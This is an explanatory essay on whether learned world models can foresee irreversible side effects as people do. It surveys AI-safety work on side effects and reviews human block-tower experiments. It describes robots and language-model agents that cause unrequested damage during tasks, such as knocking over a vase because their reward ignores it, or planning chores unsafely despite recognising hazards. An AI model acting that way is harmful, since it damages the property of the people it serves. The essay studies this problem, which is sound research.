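# Can learned world models anticipate irreversible side effects as people do?

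## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. Engineers build these models so that a robot or software agent can predict an action's results before carrying it out. This could improve safety, because a machine that can predict damage might avoid it without first causing some. People appear to work this way. They can tell at a glance that a stack is about to topple, and they leave it alone even if they have never knocked one over. It is much less clear whether a machine with a good world model would do the same, or whether someone would still have to specify, through penalties or labelled examples, which outcomes count as damage.

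Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch a book from the bottom of a stack. A glass vase stands on top of the stack, and the instructions don't mention it. The fastest way to get the book is to pull it out sideways.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot could also damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and the walls, and penalising every possible disruption may not be feasible. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. Amodei and colleagues also argued that unplanned changes are likely to be bad on average, because the existing state of a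 room tends to reflect what people want. They proposed a simple experiment, with one fixed goal and a new random layout of vases in every episode, to test whether an agent could learn to avoid the vases without being told to.

### The terms, at the shelf

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a set of lecture slides, defines a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome. Many such models do not predict every pixel. An encoder compresses the camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a predictor works on that. In the notation of Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*,

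$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the image at step $t$, $z_t$ the latent state, $a_t$ the action and $\hat z_{t+1}$ the predicted next latent state. Feeding each prediction back in, together with the next action, produces a rollout: a sequence of predicted future states. A rollout of the sideways pull might run from the book moving, to the stack tilting, to glass on the floor.

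The predicted future might also contain no broken glass, possibly because the encoder has left the vase out of the latent state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "task sufficiency" from "safety sufficiency", since two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to choose safely. A latent state that tracks the book and the gripper perfectly but omits the vase could work very well for fetching the book. Chance is another possible reason. If the vase falls on half of all pulls, a model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the two outcomes, which matches neither, so the planner never receives a prediction of a fall. Chowdhury and colleagues address this by sampling several futures for each plan.

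A side effect is a change an agent causes that its task neither asked for nor required. The broken vase is a side effect because the robot could have lifted the vase off first. A change is irreversible if the earlier state can no longer be reached, or can be reached only at a prohibitive cost. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives a broken vase as its irreversible case and marks on a wall as a reversible one, because somebody can repaint the wall even if the robot cannot. The cost condition matters because a cheap vase and an heirloom can fall in the same way, but the owner can replace only the cheap one.

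A cost signal is a number given to a learner, separate from its task reward, that says how bad an outcome is. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that act on images and spoken or written instructions, describes the usual formal setting, a constrained Markov decision process. The learner looks for a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c^{(j)}_t\Big] \le d_j \;\; \text{for } j = 1, \dots, m.$$

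Here $r_t$ is the reward for the task at step $t$, $c^{(j)}_t$ is the cost for the $j$-th kind of harm, $d_j$ is the budget for that harm, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. Somebody has to supply each $c^{(j)}$, and if none of them covers glass, breaking a vase adds no cost.

### Predicting, recognising, acting

To spare the vase as a person would, the robot has to predict that it will fall, recognise that the fall would be permanent and unwanted, and change its actions accordingly. These are separate abilities, and designers often build them as separate parts. Even the keenest advocates of world models do not expect prediction to determine which outcomes are bad. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an architecture with a world model that predicts, a cost module that scores the predicted states, and an actor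 that searches for the actions with the lowest cost. LeCun's 2026 slides show "guardrail" costs next to the task objective and outside the world model, and AMI Labs, the company where he now pursues this programme, describes its agents as planning "subject to safety guardrails".

A robot can have any one of these abilities without the others. It might predict where every shard will land and still pull, because only the book affects its score. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the same point with a robot that observes the scratch it has left on a wall but has no information that scratches are undesirable.

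A system can also recognize damage without being able to predict it, but then it recognizes the damage too late to prevent it. A classifier trained on photographs of broken glass can detect broken glass on the floor without representing how pulling a book leads to it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) point out in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* that failures such as spills are easy to identify in an image, while working out how a robot causes them is extremely hard. Damage can also become unavoidable before it is visible, as when a vase has tipped past its balance point but still looks intact.

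A robot can act safely with neither prediction nor recognition if it follows a fixed routine of clearing every stack from the top. The vase survives even though the routine contains nothing about vases.

Recognizing an irreversible side effect requires detecting that a change is permanent and judging whether it is wanted. Cracking an egg for an omelette is permanent and wanted, so permanence alone does not determine whether the robot should hold back.

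In practice, models can also recognize a hazard and still fail to avoid it. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on written descriptions of household scenes. In one test the models judged whether a single action was safe; in the other they had to plan a whole chore in a scene with about twelve potential hazards. Gemini-3-pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but completed only 78.19% of the chores safely, and every other model completed fewer than 65% safely. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because plans that failed for reasons unrelated to safety also lowered the chore score, the single-action prompt included a safety reminder, and Gemini-3-pro wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the safe actions. Agents can also fail to use the predictions available to them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026)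 reports that many language-model agents, offered a world model as an optional tool, often don't call it even when it would improve their foresight.

### Foresight and learned avoidance

Picture two robots that both lift the vase off before touching the book.

One of them learned from penalties. During training, in a simulator or with cheap crockery, it pulled many books out of stacks and was penalized for every breakage. Training adjusted its policy until it rarely pulled a book sideways from under glass. Now it receives a camera image and outputs "lift the vase first" without computing that the vase would fall. This is learned penalty avoidance, which means avoiding actions because similar ones drew penalties in training, without predicting their outcome at the time of choice.

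The other robot uses model-based foresight, which means choosing actions by predicting their outcomes with a world model. It encodes the scene and generates candidate plans, such as pulling the book out sideways, or moving the vase to the table and unstacking. It predicts each plan's results in a rollout, scores them, carries out the first steps of the best plan, then observes the scene again and replans. In the rollout of the sideways pull, the vase ends up on the floor. The robot rejects that plan if the scoring penalizes broken glass, but if the scoring counts only the time until the book is in hand, the robot chooses it and breaks the vase, despite having correctly predicted the fall.

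Foresight clearly changes where the breakages happen. *SafeDojo* (2026), which presents a training method for robots, criticizes constrained learning without a model for needing too many samples and for unsafe exploration, which in the shelf example means breaking vases to learn about them. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues for moving most of the trial and error into a learned model wherever real actions are expensive or dangerous. Foresight may also carry over better to new objects. A robot that has been penalized only for breaking glass may have no learned reaction to a laptop on top of the stack, whereas a planner could predict the laptop's fall, provided its model covers laptops and its scoring covers damage to them. Scoring that damage tends to require a penalty signal again, since methods that judge actions by imagined rollouts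 usually rely on penalties that somebody defined beforehand, according to *SafeDojo*.

Learning in imagination is a mixed case. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from planning with a model. The model's rollouts serve as training material, and the finished policy may never use the model again. A robot trained this way may have broken vases only in those rollouts. When it acts near a real vase, it is still doing learned penalty avoidance, although it learned from the model's predictions.

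LeCun distinguishes more sharply between systems that plan and systems that map a state straight to an action, with no way to imagine the action's effects. He puts agents built on language models in the second group. That seems too strong, because a language-model agent can write out the likely consequences of a step before taking it. Experiments can test whether the written forecast then affects what the agent does.

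### What a system may be told

Robots differ in how much anyone has told them about harm. From most to least explicit, the safety information can be:

1. A cost written for each harm. The designer puts a number on broken glass, another on spilled water, and so on. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, concedes that training an agent to avoid the effects under test would be trivial with explicit penalties. The trouble is that there tend to be many more side effects than anyone can enumerate.
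2. Failure labels, which are marks on recorded data saying that a given state counts as a failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses recordings in which every moment carries a label of 1 or −1 for visible hazards, with toppling blocks among its examples. Labels can train a classifier that sits on top of a finished world model, but, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes, some designs put them into the training of the world model itself. Its latent state then already reflects somebody's idea of danger.
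3. A general rule against losing options, such as the extra reward in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) for staying able to do other tasks later. The rule never mentions vases, but a smashed one rules out any later task that needs it.
4. Inference from what people do or have left in place. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a pristine carpet: if nobody has walked on it, people have presumably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.
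5. Nothing beyond the task. The robot has a goal and some record of how the world behaves.

"Without explicit cost signals" can mean three very different things: the system gets a general rule, it infers from people what to avoid, or it gets nothing beyond the task. A general rule against losing options still adds a number chosen by the designer to the reward, though it names no particular object. Inference from people needs no such number for each harm, but it works only where people's behaviour shows what they care about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) tested this inference with a simulated robot and a vase. The robot started with a correct model of how the room works and a hand-written list of features that included broken vases. It saw the room after a person, Alice, had been moving about in it, inferred that an intact vase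 was likelier if Alice cared about vases, and walked around it. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, its survival was no evidence that she cared about vases, and the robot broke it. Similarly, if nobody has ever needed the bottom book, the survival of the vase on the stack could be no evidence that people care about it.

Language models are hard to place on this list. A robot controlled by one may be given only the task, but the model's training text contains many accounts of people regretting broken things, so "inference from what people have left behind" is probably the fairer description. A safety reminder in the prompt makes the information more explicit. Every experiment in the following sections has a place on the list, and success with more explicit information does not establish success with less.

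### Collapses that the task ignores

The sideways pull can go wrong in two ways. The stack may come down and wedge the book behind the shelf, out of the arm's reach, or the book may slide free while the vase shatters. Only the shattered vase is a side effect in the strict sense. A wedged book ruins the task itself, so a robot whose only objective is to get the book already has a reason to avoid it. Saisubramanian and colleagues, who use "side effect" more broadly, observe that effects that block the task are relatively easy to identify, and that much of the research concerns effects that do not block it.

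The planner built by Chowdhury and colleagues shows how far a system can get when given only its task. In their worked example, an agent can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing ice or in 20 by going around. Half the time, the agent falls through the ice and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the planner chooses the detour. It learns which outcomes are permanent from recordings without rewards or failure labels. Training raises the estimated travel time between random pairs of states but caps it at one step between consecutive frames of a recording. Since no recorded agent ever climbs out of the water, nothing keeps the estimated time for getting out low. The method had the highest average success rate on nine simulated tasks, but its training procedure used the simulator's position log to oversample moments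 when a random outcome could occur next, though not to reveal the outcome.

In the shelf example, this planner would treat a wedged book like a fall through the ice. It would not penalize a shattered vase, even if its learned travel times correctly showed that the vase could not be restored, because it scores only the time to the goal and the breakage would not delay the book. However, the planner receives its goal as an image. If that image happens to show the vase intact beside the fetched book, breaking the vase puts the goal out of reach. The planner then has a reason to protect the vase, but only because someone gave it a goal that included the vase.

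## Experiments on how people judge whether things will fall

Psychologists often study how people predict collapses by showing them towers of blocks on a screen and asking whether each one will fall. Because a fall does no harm, the experiments measure prediction almost in isolation from the judgment that a collapse would be bad and from any effort to prevent it. People predict collapses fairly well, and they tend to err on the side of predicting a fall. Researchers disagree much more about how the mind makes these predictions.

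### How the intuitive physics engine works

The best-known explanation is the intuitive physics engine, the hypothesis that people predict physical events by running approximate, noisy mental simulations. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) made this hypothesis precise enough to test. They based their version on video game physics engines, which move virtual objects forward in small time steps and give up some precision for speed. They credit the underlying idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the brain runs models of the world much as an engineer tests a bridge design before construction.

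For a tower of blocks, the proposed process has four steps:

1. The viewer builds a rough three-dimensional scene from the image: which blocks there are, where each one sits and how heavy it is.
2. The viewer adds uncertainty. Nobody can read exact positions off a flat picture, and a breeze or a bump could disturb the tower. So each block's position shifts by a small random amount, and the scene may also get a small random push.
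3. The engine applies simple rules of gravity, friction and collision over many short time steps, to find where the blocks end up.
4. The viewer repeats steps 2 and 3 several times with fresh random numbers and averages the outcomes.

In symbols, the judgment $J$ is

$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g\big(\mathrm{physics}(x + \varepsilon_k,\; f_k)\big),$$

where $x$ is the scene as the viewer sees it, $K$ is the number of runs, $\varepsilon_k$ is the random shift in positions (with standard deviation $\sigma$), $f_k$ is the random push (whose size depends on a second setting, $\phi$), and $g$ reads the answer off the final scene. For "Will it fall?", $g$ is the share of blocks that fell. A different $g$ gives the direction of the fall, or which object goes first, from the same runs. Each run is a rollout, although in this case programmers wrote the physics rules and no system learned them.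 The model describes how people judge towers and leaves open how they came to be able to.

A single overhanging block shows what the noise does. Suppose a block sticks out over the edge of a shelf, and its centre lies 0.1 block-widths inside the edge. Under exact physics the block stays put, because its centre is above the shelf. Now let the viewer's estimate of its position have an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 block-widths. The block falls in every run in which the error moves its centre outwards by more than 0.1, which is half a standard deviation:

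$$P(\text{fall}) = P(\varepsilon > 0.1) = 1 - \Phi(0.1/0.2) = 1 - \Phi(0.5) \approx 0.31,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 31% of the simulations end in a fall even though the real block would stand. (If the support is another block with a position error of its own, the two errors combine and the figure rises to about 36%.)

For one block, the noise causes errors equally in both directions. If the block's centre were 0.1 block-widths outside the edge, the real block would fall, but 31% of the simulations would wrongly leave it standing.

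A tower differs from a single joint because it stands only if every joint holds. If a tower has three independent joints like the one above, all three hold in only 0.69³, or about 33%, of the runs, so 67% of the runs end in a collapse even though the real tower stands. If one joint is then shifted until its block's centre is 0.1 outside, the real tower falls, and about 85% of the runs end in a collapse. The noise raises the predicted chance of a fall from 0 to 67% for the tower that stands, but lowers it only from 100% to 85% for the tower that falls. These numbers are illustrative, because joints in a real tower affect each other, but the example shows how noise can bias a system towards predicting collapse even if no one designed it to be cautious.

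### Five experiments with blocks

In the first experiment by Battaglia and colleagues, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten randomly stacked blocks and rated from 1 to 7 whether each would fall. They saw every tower six times, and after each answer they watched what gravity would do to the tower. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the noisy model's predictions, where 1 is a perfect match. The noise that fit best was small, with position errors of a fifth of a block's shorter side and pushes about as strong as a light tap. When the model ran exact physics without noise, the correlation dropped to 0.64.

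People's answers were correct only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. One tower shows why the noisy model fits their answers so much better than exact physics does. Its blocks are so delicately balanced that it stands under exact physics but falls in nearly every noisy simulation, and people rated it among the least stable of all 60. Matching people's mistakes as well as their correct answers is better evidence for a model than often being right. The 66% probably understates how well people judge everyday arrangements. The researchers note that these tend to be clearly stable or clearly unstable, so noisy and exact physics mostly predict the same outcome.

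Neither practice nor feedback made a difference. A new group of 10 people, who never saw what happened to the towers, gave average ratings that correlated 0.95 with those of the first group. So people already had this ability before the experiment. An experiment on adults can't rule out that they learned it from things they had seen fall before.

The other four experiments tested whether the same engine works for different questions. The table gives the correlation of people's average judgments with the full noisy model and with an incomplete version of it.

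| Experiment | Question | Full noisy model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (exact physics) |
| 2 | In which direction will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (exact physics) |
| 3 | Will it fall, if some blocks are heavier? | 0.80 | 0.63 (ignores weight) |
| 4 | In which direction, if some blocks are heavier? | 0.78 | 0.41 (ignores weight) |
| 5 | Which colour falls off a bumped table, bump from any side? | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles) |
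| 5 | The same, bump from a known side? | 0.86 | 0.64 (ignores obstacles) |

In experiment 2, the researchers kept the noise settings from experiment 1 instead of tuning the model to the new answers. The model's predicted direction of fall was within 45 degrees of people's average answer for 89% of the towers, compared with 25% for a random guess.

Experiments 3 and 4 used blocks of two colours, one ten times as heavy as the other, and participants could tell them apart by colour. Some towers came in pairs with the same shape but with the heavy blocks in different places. Anyone judging by shape alone would give both towers in a pair the same answer. People gave different answers, and the differences correlated with the model's at 0.73 for whether the tower would fall and 0.50 for the direction it would fall.

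Experiment 5 is the closest to the situation at the shelf because participants had to predict the effect of a disturbance. They saw red and yellow blocks on a table, imagined a bump hard enough to knock at least one onto the floor, and judged which colour was more likely to fall off. The bump corresponds to the action in a world model. The researchers combined 12 block arrangements with five tables, four of which had short obstacles along the edges. People clearly took the obstacles into account. The evidence that they used the direction of the bump is weaker, since a model that ignored direction correlated 0.82 with their judgments, not significantly worse than the full model's 0.86. Their judgments did shift with the direction roughly as the full model predicted (a correlation of 0.64).

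Battaglia and colleagues tested whether people might be using shortcuts instead of simulation. They built a rival model from geometric features of each scene, such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. It predicted people's judgments less well than the simulation did in all five experiments, and again in a follow-up in which every tower had the same height. They also had to tailor the features to each experiment, while the simulation kept most of its settings. These results count against the features they tried but don't rule out a better feature or a more general rule. Battaglia and colleagues accept that geometric features may play a part in some situations.

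The engine also seems to run only a few times per judgment. Battaglia and colleagues estimated three to seven runs by comparing how much people's answers varied from one viewing to the next with how much the model's varied. So few runs give only a rough estimate of the risk. With five runs, the overhanging block from the example would stay up in all five about 16% of the time, so the same person could call it safe on one viewing and risky on the next.

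The main correlations are based on averages across participants. *Human causal perception in a cube-stacking task* (2025) points out that this averaging hides differences between individuals, so a correlation of 0.92 with the average of 13 people may not hold for any one of them.

### A mental gravity that leans

In the model of Battaglia and colleagues, gravity points straight down, and the uncertainty comes from imperfect eyesight and possible bumps. Huang and Liu's *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* instead treats the direction of gravity as uncertain.

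Ten people watched simulated collapses in which gravity leaned 0 to 45 degrees from the vertical, and judged whether each collapse looked normal. The share they called normal declined gradually as the lean grew, following a bell curve with a spread of 19.9 degrees. At a lean of that size, they still accepted about half of the collapses, whereas someone with an exact sense of gravity's direction should notice even a small lean. The spread ranged from 11.1 to 37.1 degrees between individuals.

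A second group then rated the stability of 60 towers without any feedback. Eleven people took part, and the researchers excluded one whose ratings hardly tracked the towers' real stability. On a scale from 0 for unstable to 1 for stable, people rated the towers 0.31 lower on average than exact physics did. Huang and Liu also ran each tower through 100 simulations with noisy gravity, drawing its direction from the measured bell curve each time. The average difference between people's ratings and this model's was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two models' correlations with people's ratings were similar, at 0.70 for exact physics and 0.75 for noisy gravity, because a constant offset doesn't affect a correlation. The evidence for noisy gravity therefore comes from the difference in average ratings.

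Leaning gravity may also explain why tall things look less stable than short ones. The blocks in this study were three times as long as they were wide. A block standing on end tips over once gravity leans by more than about 18 degrees, while a block lying flat needs a lean of at least 45 degrees. With a spread of 20 degrees, gravity often leans by more than 18 degrees but rarely by more than 45. In simulations of whole stacks, the bias towards collapse also grew with height.

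It is hard to establish whether the noise is in people's sense of gravity. Huang and Liu concede that exact gravity combined with random pushes or errors of perception is theoretically equivalent to their model, and would fit people's judgments just as well after tuning. They prefer their model because the spread hardly changed (17.2 degrees) when they turned the scene upside down so that gravity pulled upwards, and because each person's spread was closely matched across the two conditions. Adding a wall to shield the tower from any imagined wind also made no difference, but only three people took that test. The upside-down result seems less decisive than they suggest, because a person who is bad at tracking how blocks move would tolerate a wide range of leans whichever way up the scene was.

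Huang and Liu also showed how such a spread could develop. They simulated an agent that at first treated every direction of gravity as equally likely. The agent predicted where the blocks of a stack would end up, compared this with what happened, and made directions that led to bad predictions less likely. After training on many stacks, it settled on a downward gravity with a spread of 21.6 degrees, close to the human value. The agent saw many collapses, but no signal marked them as bad. The mismatch between prediction and outcome was therefore enough to produce the bias, though this doesn't establish that children learn the same way.

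### A safety margin and its price

Someone who mistakes a stable stack for an unstable one loses a little time clearing it from the top, while someone who mistakes an unstable stack for a stable one breaks the vase. A bias towards predicting collapse leads to more of the minor mistakes and fewer of the serious ones, much as an engineer's safety margin does.

Suppose that breaking what stands on the overhanging block would be 20 times as bad as the trouble of moving everything first. Disturbing the block without moving things then makes sense only if the chance of a fall is below 5%. Noisy simulation puts the chance at 31%, so a person relying on it would move everything first. Exact physics puts it at zero, which would justify going ahead if the person knew every position exactly and nobody ever bumped the shelf. If moving everything were half as bad as the breakage, however, the threshold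 would be 50%, and the same 31% would favour taking the risk. The simulation estimates only the chance of a fall, so how bad the breakage would be compared with moving everything has to be judged separately.

The margin reduces accuracy. Huang and Liu trained a simple classifier to judge from the simulated block positions whether a tower was stable. With leaning gravity, its accuracy peaked at 80.1%, after 27.1% of the simulated time. With exact gravity, it peaked at 95.3%, but only after 75.2% of the time. These figures describe the models, not people's accuracy or reaction times. Huang and Liu argue that the trade-off favours survival, because it is better to get away from a crumbling cliff quickly than to assess it perfectly. It could be worse in a crowded kitchen, where a person or robot that acted on every such warning would take apart many stable stacks.

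People's caution may have a source besides noise. Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*, showed adults and children a single object tilted at the edge of a table and asked whether it would fall to the floor or back onto the table. Both groups started to expect a fall to the floor at smaller tilts than physics requires. Symmetric noise should not cause this bias, because at the true tipping point it would send half of the simulated objects each way, and a single object has no extra joints to fail. *Human causal perception in a cube-stacking task* describes two experiments by Samuel and Kerzel in 2011 that used lopsided flat shapes. People placed a shape's centre of mass slightly too far from the side on which it would fall, which should have made the shapes look more stable, but they still judged the shapes less stable than they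 were. So people may add some caution to what their noisy predictions produce, although none of these experiments tested whether that caution grows when more is at stake.

### Judging by shape, and at a glance

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether people need to simulate to judge stability. People might instead judge it from an object's shape, particularly its geometric centroid, the average position of all its material. An object of uniform density stays up if its centroid lies over the support.

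Adults and children of about five to seven judged whether 11 objects would fall. In one experiment, two objects differed in height but tipped at the same angle because of where their centroids were, and both age groups treated them alike. In another, the objects had the same height but different centroids, and their tipping angles differed by 8.5 degrees. Adults noticed the difference, although their estimates differed by only 3.8 degrees, while children's estimates did not reliably differ. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, which did no simulation, on an object's tilt and one geometric feature: its centroid, its height, the size of its base or the ratio of its top to its bottom. Together the classifiers accounted for 88% of the variation in adults' answers and 83% in children's, with the centroid contributing most. A neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs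 also matched people's answers fairly well.

This shows that people could do the task without simulation. It is weaker evidence that they do, because for a single rigid object the centroid rule is the correct physics, so an accurate simulation would give the same answer. The position of the centre also determined the outcome in the example of the overhanging block. Simulation and the centroid rule can give different answers when there are many blocks, uneven weights or a bump from the side, and the geometric features tried by Battaglia and colleagues did worse in those cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simulation may well help people judge two or more objects, or objects with unexpected weight. The reaction times in their study were also ambiguous. People took no longer when the object had further to fall, which counts against a full simulation of the fall. They did take longer when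 it had a larger angle to turn through, but that could reflect how difficult the individual trials were. The classifiers also did not reproduce people's caution, because all of them erred slightly in the opposite direction.

The speed of people's judgments is another argument against simulation. The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reported in 2016 that people pick up the stability of a random tower in a fraction of a second, which seems too fast to simulate the scene several times. Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019) similarly suggest that people may read stability more or less directly from the image. They found that a single image feature was the best predictor of both people's stability judgments and those of neural networks.

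Later experiments looked for signs that people visually detect instability before they think about it. *Seeing Intuitive Physics*, a collection of work by Scholl and co-workers, includes a 2024 experiment in which Wong, Shah and Scholl showed a tower to one eye and a flickering pattern to the other, which hid the tower from awareness for a while. People became aware of unstable towers sooner than stable ones, even when the two towers had the same outline and differed only in the horizontal position of one block. Sankar, Beck and Uddenberg (2026) expected stable towers to be easier to detect, on the theory that people more easily see what they expect to see. In preliminary work reported in *Does physical stability facilitate visual detection?*, they briefly flashed towers and scrambled blocks, asked people to tell them apart, and found no such advantage. The two results are in tension but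 don't flatly contradict each other, because the second study looked for an advantage for stable towers and used a different method. Both come from short conference abstracts.

Vision also does not always prioritize danger. In a 2023 experiment in the same collection, Shah and colleagues showed people two versions of a stable tower in quick succession, with one block slightly shifted. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people were far better at noticing shifts that made the tower harder to knock over than shifts that made it easier.

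The speed of people's perception is hard to reconcile with careful simulation of a whole collapse, but much easier to reconcile with a few rough, short simulations. Huang and Liu found that people's variability best matched three simulations per judgment, and a simulation used only to predict whether a tower falls can stop as soon as the first blocks start to move. People may also see at once that a tower looks unstable, then use simulation when the details matter, such as which way it will fall and what it will hit.

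### Mistakes that a simulator should not make

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist, make the broadest criticism. They argue that simulation is both too weak and too strong as a theory of how people reason about the physical world.

Simulation alone is too weak an explanation because people know things that it predicts badly or not at all. Anyone can tell that marbles in a sealed jar will still be in the jar after a good shake. Simulating this would require knowing exactly where each marble started and working out every collision, whereas a rule about closed containers gives the answer at once. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* treats simulation as one candidate mechanism and suggests that reasoning from rules could be about as flexible, provided the rules concern general physical behaviour and not particular kinds of scene. The experiments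 of Battaglia and colleagues tested features of particular towers, not general rules of this kind.

The claim that people predict falling by simulating it accurately is too strong, because they make systematic errors that a reasonably good simulator would avoid. *Seeing Intuitive Physics* recounts that many people who try to hit a mark on the floor by dropping a ball while walking let go directly above the mark, as if the ball would not keep moving forward. Battaglia and colleagues reply that such findings come mostly from explicit reasoning about simple problems, and that people often do very well when the situation is concrete and moving. That could explain errors on trick questions on paper, but *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* reviews errors that persist in realistic settings. For instance, people overestimate how much an object's weight affects its falling speed,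 even when making predictions about real objects they can handle.

In 2020, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found a clearer problem with the idea that people judge likelihood by running mental simulations and counting the outcomes. They showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely one event was, or how likely two events were together. Participants consistently rated the pair as more likely than one of its members, which is logically impossible. For example, every simulation in which a ball hits a box and the box then falls is also one in which the box falls, so the count for the pair can't exceed the count for the box falling. If people ran only a few simulations, and separate ones for each question, chance would sometimes reverse the order, but not consistently across many people.

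In 2021, Bass and colleagues responded with a theory of partial simulation. As Liu and colleagues describe it, people simulate only the part of a scene that seems relevant. Someone asked whether the box will fall may leave the ball out of the simulation, so the box stays where it is. If asked whether the ball will hit the box and the box will fall, the same person includes the ball, and the simulated box falls. Mentioning an extra event can therefore make the whole sequence seem more likely. Bass and colleagues found that a model of this kind closely matched people's judgments in scenes like those Ludwin-Peery and colleagues had used. Partial simulation can explain these judgments, but it makes the simulation theory harder to refute, because almost any error might be attributed to something the person left out unless the model specifies in advance what counts as relevant.

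Recent work has mostly moved towards such compromises. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) treats mental simulation as an approximation with shortcuts like those engineers use. It describes evidence that people mentally fill in the hollows of objects, and so expect collisions too early when one object has a notch or a gap. Random noise would not produce that pattern. For collisions, at least, this error is also cautious, because people imagine objects taking up more room than they do. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (2026) describes a hybrid account from psychology in which people apply simple rules to whatever parts of a problem they can and simulate only the rest. Battaglia and colleagues had already found hints of this in 2013, when people seemed to fall back on rules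 of thumb for problems that would have taken too long to simulate precisely.

If people simulate only part of a scene, someone focused on the book at the bottom of the stack on the shelf might simulate the book, the hand and the nearest part of the stack, but leave out the vase. The vase would then break for much the same reason as when a robot's latent state omits it. If vision picks out unstable things early, as the experiment by Wong, Shah and Scholl suggests, the person could notice a teetering vase and include it in the simulation before pulling. They would have no such cue if the vase sat firmly on the stack and became unstable only once the book moved.

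## Whether people use these predictions to avoid damage

In most of the tower experiments, people predicted what a stack would do if nobody touched it. Someone reaching for the bottom book has to predict what the stack will do without it, and care enough about the result to act differently. People are fairly good at predicting what happens when something is removed. The evidence that prediction alone keeps them from causing damage is much weaker, because by the time researchers can test them, they have already learned from falls, breakages and other people's alarm that some outcomes are bad.

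### Taking a block away

Zhou, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Mental Jenga*, proposed a counterfactual simulation model of physical support, in which people judge whether one object holds up others by imagining it gone and simulating what would happen. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, writes that counterfactual simulation requires a mental model of the world, the ability to change something in that model, and the capacity to simulate the consequences. A world model does something similar when it predicts the result of an action.

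The model works like the intuitive physics engine, with a removal added. Besides the usual errors in position, it gives the blocks that rested on the deleted one a small, roughly upward push, as a hand pulling it out might, and adds some noise to how blocks bounce off each other. Each remaining block $i$ falls off the table in a share $p_i$ of the runs. The model's rating of how responsible the removed block was for keeping the others up is

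$$R = a + b \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of other blocks, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to people's ratings.

Participants saw pictures of block towers on a table, with one block coloured black. In the first two experiments, one group clicked on the blocks they thought would fall off the table if the black block weren't there, another estimated how many would fall, and a third rated how responsible the black block was for the others staying on the table. The third experiment asked about only one white block. Zhou and colleagues compared their model with one that used visible features, such as each block's height and distance from the table's edge, instead of simulation. The results table gives correlations.

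| Experiment | People included | Simulation model with people's predictions | Feature model with people's predictions | One group's predictions with another's responsibility ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random towers | 104 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 2. Same towers, different block removed | 123 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 3. Effect on one white block | 75 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The second experiment is the best evidence for simulation. It used six towers and changed only which block was black, so a tower's overall shape could not explain why people's answers differed. Once the researchers added the simulation's predictions to a statistical model of people's choices, no visible feature contributed significantly.

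People's accuracy is harder to interpret. In the first experiment, participants classified 77% of blocks correctly, but only about a sixth of the blocks would have fallen, so someone who always answered "nothing falls" would have scored about 84% while missing every fall. Participants caught 67% of the falls, but they also wrongly marked 21% of the blocks that would have stayed as falling. Since most blocks would have stayed, these errors brought the total marked to more than one and a half times the number that would have fallen, which fits the bias towards predicting collapse.

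The white block in the third experiment is more like the vase, because people had to predict what would happen to one particular object. Zhou and colleagues report that people on average gave only 61% probability to the correct answer. The researchers chose towers that covered the whole range from certain to uncertain, so everyday stacks are probably easier to predict.

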